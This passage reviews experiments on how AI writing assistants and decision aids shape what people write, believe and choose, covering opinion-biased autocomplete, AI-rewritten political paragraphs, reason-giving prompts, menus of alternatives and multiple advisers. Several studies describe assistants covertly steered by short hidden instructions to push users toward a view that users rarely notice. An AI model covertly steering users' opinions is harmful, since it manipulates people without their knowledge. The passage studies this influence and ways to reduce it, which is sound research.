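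These effects don't always occur together. The doctor might send the draft to save time and stay worried, or she might delete it, write her own reply and still end up less worried. An acceptance rate measures only the part of the effect on the text that comes from copied words.

### Effects on the text

Researchers first found that suggestions change what people write in studies of predictive typing, which offers the next word or phrase as somebody writes. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Arnold and colleagues showed that people wrote more positive reviews when the suggestions leaned positive and more negative reviews when they leaned negative.

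In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested a continuation in grey whenever they paused, and they could accept it word by word with the tab key. For one group of these writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other group, that it is bad.

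Independent judges then labelled the sentences. We score a sentence as 1 if it argues that social media is good, −1 if it argues that social media is bad, and 0 otherwise. The control group's sentences averaged about −0.1, and each assistant moved the average by about 0.29 towards the view its suggestions favoured.

Most participants didn't hand the task over. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The remaining quarter were mixed, usually because the participant began a sentence and accepted the assistant's ending. We can roughly estimate how much of the 0.29 came from these accepted words. The judges found that 86% of the assistant's full sentences supported its assigned side, as did 62% of the sentences it completed for a participant. Averaged over the two assistants, the control group's slight lean cancels out,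 so if accepted text was as one-sided as suggested text in general, it would have moved the average by about

$$0.115(0.86)+0.25(0.62)\approx 0.25.$$

That is most of the difference, but the suggestions probably contributed less, because participants who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of them, and some of these participants would have made the same point anyway.

Convenience also played a part. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds moved the most, by 0.38, but those who spent four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, still moved by 0.20.

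A suggestion can also affect the text when nobody copies it. To measure this, a researcher needs to know how similar people's writing would have been to the suggestion had they not seen it. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion on screen and one without. Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the same suggestion, including those from people who hadn't seen it.

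One of the study's measures divides the number of different words two texts share by the number that appear in either. When the suggestion was a complete answer to a question about the story, this overlap averaged 0.128 for people who saw it and 0.104 for people who didn't. For two texts with 100 different words each, that is about 23 shared words rather than about 19. The texts also became more alike in structure and sentiment, though not detectably in overall meaning.

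The increase is small, and most of the similarity would have existed anyway because everyone was writing about the same story. A high overlap between a doctor's reply and a draft would also prove little unless researchers compared the draft with replies from doctors who never saw it. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory, and they excluded seven people who had used outside AI tools.

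In the other task, which was creative, the suggestion was a list of key points and a proposed structure. Only the sentiment of participants' writing moved significantly closer to it. An outline may leave writers freer than a finished answer does, but each format was used for a different task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the task. Of the 37 participants who reported using a suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and 10 mentioned taking wording.

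For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions, with the suggestions appearing as they had on screen, and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers turned to judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, then developed the idea it contained. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything.

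Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions with one-sided assistants. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had raised it, even after they controlled for text the writer had directly accepted. Part of this link may exist because the assistant continues what the writer has already typed. A writer who has begun on cyberbullying will get suggestions about it, and would probably have kept writing about it without them. The interviews make it more believable that some topics did come from the assistant.

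### Effects on the writer's opinion

After the writing task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their own view. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued for social media. The assistant that argued against social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Both shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the size of the effect on the text, which suggests that many people wrote things they didn't come to believe.

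It isn't clear from this experiment whether the act of writing mattered. The control group saw no arguments, and participants might have changed their minds just as much if they had only read the assistant's arguments in a leaflet.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested this possibility in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 and instructed to favor standardized testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of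 the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about several issues, most of which were included to disguise the study's purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had written with the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. This difference is about an eighth of the scale's full range.

The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list. This is good evidence that information alone doesn't explain the shift, but it doesn't prove that the act of writing does. People with the list saw the arguments once, before they began, while people with the assistant saw them repeatedly, each time worded to fit the sentence they were writing. A fairer test might show a third group the same phrases at the same moments, but in a panel they couldn't insert text from.

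In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now used GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who was asked to discuss whether the death penalty should be illegal. When the participant typed "In my view," the assistant continued that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

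Williams-Ceci and colleagues had measured these participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could follow how each person changed. People who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change. Measuring opinions beforehand is a better design than the one Jakesch and colleagues used in 2023. They asked about earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced how people remembered them.

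Most participants who had an assistant rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Jakesch and colleagues had similarly found that even when the assistant argued against a participant's own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. As with the shoppers who underestimated the effect of AI summaries, we can't measure the influence by asking the people involved.

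The experiments don't identify the cause of the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. Another possibility is that the assistant's arguments are easier to recall when people answer the survey question. In that case the shift should fade within days, whereas a person who has concluded that she supports standardized testing might go on supporting it. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the task, so they don't show whether the shift lasts.

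### Influence on people who accept nothing

Roughly 30% of the participants with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* both report that the shift occurred even among participants who used none of the suggested text.

If this is right, the upper limit on influence that we calculated from an acceptance rate can be too low, because it assumes that rejected suggestions have no effect. A writer who never presses the tab key still reads the suggestions and may be persuaded by some of the arguments in them, even though the software records only rejections.

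Williams-Ceci's own wording is a little more cautious. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", and that mere exposure "may be enough". An average can shift with these people included without each group having shifted. Let $m_a$ be the average movement of people who accepted something and $m_n$ the average movement of those who accepted nothing. If the overall shift was half a point, then

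$$0.7\,m_a+0.3\,m_n=0.5.$$

The equation holds if both groups moved by 0.5, but it also holds if the people who accepted nothing didn't move and the others moved by about 0.71.

Analyzing the 30% separately would solve the arithmetic problem but create another, because they chose to refuse. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. The refusers here probably included many people who already disliked standardized testing, so comparing them with the whole control group would make the assistant look less influential than it was. The second experiment offers a way around this because it has opinions from weeks earlier, so each refuser's later opinion can be compared with her earlier one.

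It is also plausible for other reasons that suggestions influence writers who don't accept them. Bhat and colleagues found that suggested topics appeared in essays beyond the text that writers had accepted, and the effect resembles anchoring.

### Planted bias and ordinary models

In all of these experiments on opinion, the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided. The experiments therefore show how such suggestions can affect a writer's opinion, but not how one-sided ordinary suggestions are.

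Ordinary AI suggestions may push writers toward one side much less than those in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who had to work to keep their model on its assigned side. They first put a single hidden instruction at the start of the text, but when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the model did too. They then added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without it, a person with a firm view would mostly have received suggestions that agreed with her, which might strengthen her opinion but wouldn't convert her to the model's.

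On the other hand, the instructions were only about a sentence long, and anyone who runs a writing assistant could add them. Users would probably not notice, since few participants did. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about deliberate steering than about the habits that models pick up in training.

### What readers are told

Evidence about the effect on readers comes from a study of ordinary models with no planted bias. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. For each proposal, a writer rated her agreement from 0 to 100, listed her reasons, and then wrote a full paragraph. One of three models available in mid-2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) received either the rating, the reasons or the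 paragraph and produced its own paragraph, which the writer edited until it reflected her opinion.

Writers made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so saving effort can't explain this preference. When Röttger and colleagues asked why, just over half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better.

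A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers. On a 100-point scale, they rated the AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their politics. They also rated the assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative, and found them more optimistic and less angry. All three models changed readers' impressions by about the same amount on average, and nearly always in the same direction.

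Readers' impressions changed more when the writer supplied less. Across the 20 qualities they rated on a 100-point scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's numerical rating and 10.2 when it was given her list of reasons. The change was 6.0 points when the model was told to improve her full paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. A doctor who drafts her own reply and asks an assistant to tidy it would probably stay closer to what she meant than one who starts from the assistant's draft, but even the tidied reply may sound more certain than she is.

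Röttger and colleagues call these differences distortions, but their comparison doesn't support so strong a word. They compared the AI's paragraph with the writer's own, which may not have expressed the writer's view well. Somebody who holds a firm view but writes hesitantly will seem more extreme with the AI's help, and that impression may be more accurate. The writers who said the AI put their opinion better could therefore be right. But when asked, they also said they wouldn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, so at least some of them approved text with an effect they objected to.

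The changed impressions can affect what readers do. In one follow-up, 802 readers each received 20 pence per round and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph. They knew that the author would receive three times what they gave and could choose how much to return, so a larger gift meant more trust. On average, readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

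Both effects were larger when the AI changed the impression of the writer more. When it changed the impression only a little, its text was no more persuasive than the writer's. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the distortion causes both effects. Another explanation is that the AI changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weakest. A clear argument would persuade more readers than a muddled one, even if both expressed the same position.

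We should be careful about applying these figures to the doctor. Her reply concerns facts about one patient, she is responsible for what it says, and she may read a draft more closely than a paid participant reads a paragraph on a randomly assigned subject. Röttger and colleagues also expect people to edit more when the stakes are higher. But the patient has the same problem as their readers, because she can't tell which words reflect the doctor's judgement. If the draft sounds more confident than the doctor is, the patient may wait longer before writing again.

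### Warnings and better drafts

Warnings have mostly failed to reduce the influence of AI writing assistance. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some participants learned before they started that the assistant was biased, and others learned it straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. Röttger and colleagues repeated their writing task with 669 new people and randomly chose some of them to see a notice, which they had to acknowledge before editing. One version said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the versions detectably changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own, compared with showing no notice.

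Warnings did help people who planned a trip with a manipulative chatbot, but each of those warnings appeared when the chatbot tried to manipulate them and referred to a particular message. With a general notice, the writer has to work out which sentence is the problem. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings may need to appear alongside the biased suggestions, which would require software that can recognise such suggestions.

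Changing the draft works better, though users like the result less. Röttger and colleagues first gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, which made no significant difference. They then had it write several versions and used two other models, trained on the readers' ratings, to pick the one that would make the writer seem about as extreme as her own paragraph would. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers also preferred the AI's paragraph less often, in 48.8% of cases rather than 58.9%, probably because the chosen versions also sounded less confident and less clear.

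Training on accepted suggestions should pull code suggestions towards what the user was about to write. But people in these experiments preferred paragraphs that differed from what they had written, so a company that trained its writing assistant to win acceptance might keep the added confidence and the added extremity that comes with it.

### Giving reasons for each decision

Another approach is to require writers to explain why they accept or reject each suggestion. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions. Four were sound, and the other four each had a deliberate flaw: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a misinterpretation of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.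 Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to also give a brief written reason for each decision.

| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
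| Median time, all other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and no fewer sound ones, so they were being more selective rather than rejecting more of everything. The small rise in sound suggestions accepted could be due to chance. So could the fall in the share of students who accepted all eight suggestions, though that result was close to statistically significant. These students also took more than twice as long. Tao and colleagues can't say whether giving reasons or taking extra time made the difference, because no group spent the same time writing something unrelated to the decision.

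Having to decide on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help by itself. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, as many commercial assistants allow, and 32% did so, compared with 31% of students who had to decide on each one but didn't have to explain. Requiring an explanation also avoided the problem that Beck and colleagues found when only people who disagreed with the AI had extra work to do, because students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion.

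Many of the reasons students gave were weak. Some accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and others rejected them for mistaken reasons. Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More of them objected that it contradicted or was irrelevant to their argument, so they might have accepted an invented theory that supported it.

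The trade-off would also be different in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of an assistant's suggestions contain a serious flaw. Among students who didn't accept everything, giving reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion. Suppose five suggestions in 100 are flawed, and the requirement still lowers the acceptance of flawed ones by 24 percentage points. It would then stop 1.2 flawed suggestions and add about 37 minutes, or roughly half an hour for each one stopped. That may be worthwhile for a doctor's advice about a drug, but hardly for a routine email. People might also do worse at spotting flaws when flaws are rare.

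For a model's preferences, the acceptance rate for sound suggestions matters more than the rate for flawed ones, because a preference among workable options gives a careful reader no error to catch. "Dizziness is common in the first weeks and usually passes" may be true, and a doctor who had to justify sending it could easily do so, even though she would have asked the patient to come in. The students who had to give reasons still accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, but Tao and colleagues didn't measure how many of those changes the students would have made on their own.

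## Whether offering several alternatives reduces the effect

An assistant could offer the doctor a *menu*, a set of two or more alternatives proposed together, instead of asking her to justify the reassuring draft. One draft might say that dizziness usually passes, and another might ask the patient to come in for a blood pressure check. The doctor already wanted to see the patient, so she would probably send the second draft.

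Offering several alternatives should weaken a model's influence. The doctor only has to decide whether a single draft is good enough, but if she gets two, she has to compare them and can see from their differences that there is a decision to make. Several alternatives should also weaken the impression that the assistant endorses a particular reply, which matters because Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people could read them as advice.

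But the same model usually writes all the alternatives, and it may write the same reply twice in different words. Users may still most often accept the one that comes first or is labeled "recommended". Comparing alternatives also takes effort, and a busy doctor may avoid it by sending the draft at the top.

Whether extra options help the user depends on which options the AI offers. In the agenda-setter example, the user's ideal is at 0, and she accepts a proposal of 5 because doing the work herself would be as bad as accepting 6. If the AI offers both 5 and 1, she chooses 1. If it offers 5 and 7, she still chooses 5, so the extra option doesn't help her and may even make the 5 look moderate.

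Extra options help only if they differ enough. Suppose the AI draws each option at random from between 0 and 10. A single option is 5 away from her ideal on average, and the best of $K$ options is

$$\frac{10}{K+1}$$

away, or 2.5 with three options. If the model only ever produces options between 4.5 and 5.5, the best of three is still 4.75 away on average. Coding agents may be closer to this narrow range on some questions. In Amplifying's tests, three runs of the same prompt usually agreed, so a menu made by simply asking again would often list the same tool three times.

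### One treatment plan or several

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) compared offering several options with offering a single recommendation in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They asked 228 critical care physicians in the United States to choose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, the physicians decided how much intravenous fluid to give, if any, and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

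The AI system searched hospital records for the 100 patients most similar to the one being treated, grouped them by treatment, and estimated the risk of death for each of twelve treatment plans. One group of physicians saw the plan with the lowest estimated risk. Another saw two or three low-risk plans to consider, and the rest saw one to three high-risk plans to avoid. Each physician made decisions about four to six patients and received no advice on one of them, as a baseline. Five sepsis experts who hadn't seen the AI's output had rated every available treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

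| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was often poor because the researchers had chosen complex cases. In the records of 6,928 earlier patients, the system's recommendations looked better overall than what the patients' doctors had done, but not in several kinds of complex case.

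The only statistically significant difference between the observed rates was that physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimally more often than those who saw options to avoid. The single recommendation's leads of about 8 points over the menu and about 9 points over no advice could be due to chance. In a further analysis, Sivaraman and colleagues also counted treatments that the experts rated nearly as highly, and adjusted for the quality of the advice. The single recommendation then did significantly better than both the menu and no advice. This makes its lead more believable, but the analysis was one of several on the same data. Physicians who saw the menu did about as well as those who had no advice.

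The menu still influenced physicians' choices. Physicians shown a single recommendation chose that plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, a rise of 18.8 percentage points. Those shown a menu chose one of its plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% without advice, a rise of 22.9 points. Because the menu listed two or three plans, the average rise per plan was roughly 8 to 11 points. Each plan on the menu therefore gained less on average than a single recommended plan, but the AI's plans together gained at least as much.

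The earlier formula, influence $=(1-b)k$, gives a similar result. The single recommendation moved about 20% of the choices that would otherwise have gone elsewhere ($18.8/92.0$), and the menu moved about 27% ($22.9/84.4$).

These are rough calculations from the published averages. Sivaraman and colleagues did not test the two rises against each other, and the difference between them may well be due to chance. The average per plan could also be misleading, because the menu always included the plan that the other group saw as the single recommendation, and that plan might have gained most of the 22.9 points.

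A menu can also draw people to options that hardly anyone would otherwise choose. For the three patients whose menus were poor, physicians without advice chose a plan on the menu 1.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for physicians who saw the menu. The increase was larger when the menu was good, from 29.7% to 57.2%, but the two increases didn't differ significantly, so it isn't clear that physicians could tell a good menu from a poor one.

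Warnings about what to avoid had less effect, mostly because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway. But when the AI wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so the AI still influenced decisions without recommending a treatment. Leaving out a recommendation also annoyed some users, and 23 physicians said warnings were less helpful than recommendations.

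### How physicians adapted poor advice

Physicians chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the single recommendation. Many improved on a bad recommendation by changing the plan slightly rather than simply ignoring it.

Sivaraman and colleagues arranged treatments on a grid of fluids and vasopressors. They called a plan *adjacent* to the AI's if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other, as when a physician accepted the AI's advice about fluids but added a vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they chose one 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. The rise under poor advice wasn't significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the fall under good advice. Under poor advice,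 adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

One of the patients was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation for her were 24 percentage points more likely to make a vasopressor conditional on her response to fluid than those who saw none. The AI could not have recommended this, because none of its twelve plans was conditional. Software that logged acceptances would have recorded a rejection for each of these physicians, although the recommendation had probably changed what many of them did. The weight of advice would count such a partial move, but it can only be calculated when the options lie on a numerical scale.

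Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient when it conflicted with their own view. Physicians shown a single recommendation were more likely to report that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw a menu had to work out how the options fitted together, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". These comments support the explanation, but only seven people wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the case, five of them in the single-recommendation group.

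Part of the result could have come from physicians moving partway towards the AI's plan, as people often do with advice. In the cases with poor recommendations, the best treatment seems usually to have been next to the recommended one, so a physician could land on it this way without recognising what was wrong with the recommendation. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, and it covers only six patients. A new experiment could test this explanation with cases where the best treatment is far from the AI's plan.

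Some AI suggestions also leave little to adapt. A physician can give a little less fluid than the AI suggests, but when an agent chooses between PostgreSQL and MongoDB, the developer has to either keep its choice or replace it. She can adapt only smaller details, such as the table names or the connection library.

### When the alternatives are nearly the same

Offering several similar alternatives can push people further from their original plan than offering just one. Altinger, Maher and colleagues tested this with 402 American physicians in May 2024 for *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. In one scenario, a patient with back pain asked for three more days of oxycodone, an opioid. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. Some physicians saw one, and others saw two, three or four with similar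 risks and benefits.

Of the physicians who saw one alternative, 30.5% gave up the opioid, compared with 56.4% of those who saw several. Offering more than two made little difference. The rate was 55.2% with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four, although each of these figures comes from fewer than 70 physicians.

If the menu had worked by giving each physician a better chance of finding a drug she liked, a third and fourth drug should have helped at least a little more. The menu may instead have changed the question from "this drug or the opioid?" to "which of these drugs?", or made the opioid seem like the exception. We can't tell from the trial which explanation is right.

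The finding contradicts earlier research by Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), who examined in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives* whether extra options could lead people to choose something they would have declined if they had fewer. According to Altinger and colleagues, Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that a second alternative made physicians more likely to keep the existing plan because the decision became harder. Altinger and colleagues repeated one of the 1995 scenarios, about a patient with hip pain, and found the opposite. When physicians were offered one alternative, 57.5% departed from the existing plan, compared with 67.8% when they were offered two. The newer trial is better evidence about present-day physicians, but its participants made hypothetical decisions and were told to assume that there was no single right answer.

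The alert was meant to move physicians away from opioids, so a stronger push was welcome. The same mechanism could also promote a model's preference. An agent might ask whether a developer wants PostgreSQL from one hosting company or another. She can choose the host, but both options use PostgreSQL, and comparing them may distract her from considering whether she wants PostgreSQL at all.

Early evidence from writing supports the same conclusion. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four short emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions on screen at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, a much weaker model than those in use now. The program listed the model's most likely phrases without trying to make them different from each other.

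| | One suggestion | Three | Six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lists from which the writer accepted and kept a phrase | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Suggested words in the finished email | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Accepted phrases that the writer then edited | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Average time per email | 188 seconds | 209 seconds | 247 seconds |

More suggestions led writers to use more of the model's words. Given an average email length of about 45 to 48 words, the share of suggested words rose from about a third with one suggestion to more than 40% with three or six. But the acceptance rate per suggestion shown fell from 10% with one suggestion to about 5% with three and 3% with six, so the choice of denominator again reverses the apparent trend.

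This doesn't prove that the menus had more influence. Showing six phrases makes it more likely that one matches what the writer was about to type, which could also explain the lower editing rate. Still, these results would be discouraging for a company that introduced menus to make people rely less on its model's wording.

In lists of six, writers also selected the first phrase more often (5.8% of the time) than the last (1.6%). Because the program put the most likely phrase first, we can't tell how much of this gap comes from the order and how much from the quality of the phrase. Shuffling the list would have separated the two. Either way, most people who took a phrase from the list took one of those the model ranked as most likely.

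### Opinions from more than one source

A second model might provide the variety that one model's suggestions lack. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of second opinions in three experiments. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some also saw an earlier participant's opinion.

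In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion made participants less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. The more often the second opinion disagreed with the AI, the less participants followed the AI. In the second experiment, with 516 people, it made little difference whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a human peer or another AI model.

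Accuracy didn't improve because the peers often disagreed with the AI when it was right. Those who disagreed most often did so on about 14 of the 20 reviews, but the AI was wrong about only five, so at least nine of those disagreements were with a correct recommendation. A second opinion can weaken a model's influence by contradicting it, but it improves decisions only if it tends to contradict the model when the model is wrong.

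Lu and colleagues then let participants decide when to request a second opinion. People who requested at least one seemed to follow fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. This is promising for a button for requesting another view, but these participants chose to ask, so they may already have been more careful than the others.

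People can be more likely to follow several advisers who agree than a single adviser. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a small prediction program that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o worded the explanations for its predictions.

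People predicted income correctly 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Having three advisers produced a similar gain in predicting whether someone would want a second date, but no significant gain in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Five advisers were no better than three.

When one of the three advisers dissented, participants were much more likely to keep a correct answer about income, but also much less likely to accept a correction. When their first answer was right and the majority of the advisers was wrong, they kept it 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 60% if one dissented. When their first answer was wrong and the majority was right, they switched 90% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 46% if one dissented.

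It can be sensible to give a unanimous panel more weight. If three advisers make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that they are right when they all agree is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 93\%.$$

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time. If they are copies of each other, they always agree, and their shared answer is still right only 70% of the time. Three matching answers from independent models would look the same to the user. This is a serious problem for menus and panels from a single model, because they can look like independent confirmation when they are closer to repetition. Using models from different companies should help, but only to the extent that their errors and preferences differ.

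### Lists that get longer when the model is unsure

A menu's length can also depend on the model's uncertainty. A *conformal prediction set* is a list of answers that a statistical procedure makes just long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The list may contain one answer when the model is confident and five when it isn't, whereas a *top-k set* always contains the same number of answers.

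*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 people on three tasks. Top-k sets mostly improved accuracy compared with a control group. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with top-k sets in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The two kinds of set contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage must have come from the conformal sets' shorter average length or from what their length indicated about the model's uncertainty.

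This is the best evidence here that a menu can improve accuracy. It suggests that the sepsis menus might have worked better if they had offered only one plan whenever the evidence was clear. The comparison isn't exact, because the sepsis experiment used only difficult cases, for which a well-made menu might have listed many plans.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for people to use a prediction set is not well defined. Suppose a set contains flu and pneumonia. A doctor can't tell from the set whether the model assigns them equal probability or assigns flu ten times as much, and she may need to know that to choose a treatment. She may also have information about the patient that the model lacks.

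A more basic problem with applying the 95% guarantee to model preferences is that it makes sense only when there is a right answer for the set to include. If PostgreSQL and MongoDB would both work, the procedure would not detect an error in a set that lists only PostgreSQL. Researchers could base the sets on what developers chose, but those choices might already reflect earlier AI suggestions.

### Evidence without a recommendation

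An assistant could also show evidence for and against each possibility and leave the user to decide. Replacing recommendations with descriptive flags kept people's decisions unbiased in the study of mental health emergencies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested a related design with 290 people in Britain. Participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. One group had no AI help. Three groups received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

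Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so Benk and Miller looked at the kinds of error people made. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how much evidence she needs before saying yes. Let $H$ be the share of real themes that a person accepts and $F$ the share of false themes that she accepts. With $Z$ converting each share into standard deviations, her evidence threshold is

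$$c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H)+Z(F)].$$

A lower threshold $c$ means that a person says yes more readily. People who received only a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people who had no help. Adding an explanation increased the difference to 0.34. Adding the tool for exploring alternatives left it at 0.21, so the chance to look at other interpretations didn't undo the recommendation's effect. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 lower than people who had no help, but this difference was not significant.

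It isn't clear that the lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was harmful. The group without help had a very cautious threshold of about 1.16. At that threshold, a person of moderate ability (a difference of 1 between $Z(H)$ and $Z(F)$) would accept about 25% of real themes and 5% of false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.19 would raise these figures to about 32% and 7%. If half the themes were real and both errors were equally bad, she would be slightly better off. For a forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person, the extra false alarms could matter much more.

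The evidence for the design without a recommendation is also weaker than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests, because its estimated effect of 0.09 is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as that of a plain recommendation. Decisions also took longer with this design, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9. Most users wouldn't accept that delay when naming tables, but some might when choosing a database.

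### Variety among choices

A menu can make people's choices more varied than a single proposal would and still steer them away from the options it leaves out. Suppose that 40% of developers would choose PostgreSQL on their own, 30% MySQL, 20% SQLite and 10% MongoDB. Half accept whatever an agent proposes, and the rest choose as they would on their own. If the agent proposes only PostgreSQL, 70% of developers choose it. If the agent offers PostgreSQL and MySQL, and those who accept split evenly between the two, 45% choose PostgreSQL and 40% choose MySQL. In both cases, the combined share of SQLite and MongoDB falls from 30% to 15%.

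| | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQLite | MongoDB | Chance that two developers choose the same |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No proposal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| PostgreSQL alone | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 53% |
| Menu of PostgreSQL and MySQL | 45% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

The menu preserves much of the variety that the single proposal removes. It also reduces the model's total influence, shifting 15 percentage points of developers between databases instead of 30. But SQLite and MongoDB lose exactly as many users as they do under the single proposal. If nine in ten developers who accept a suggestion take the first item, PostgreSQL's share returns to 65%, and the menu does little to reduce the effect.

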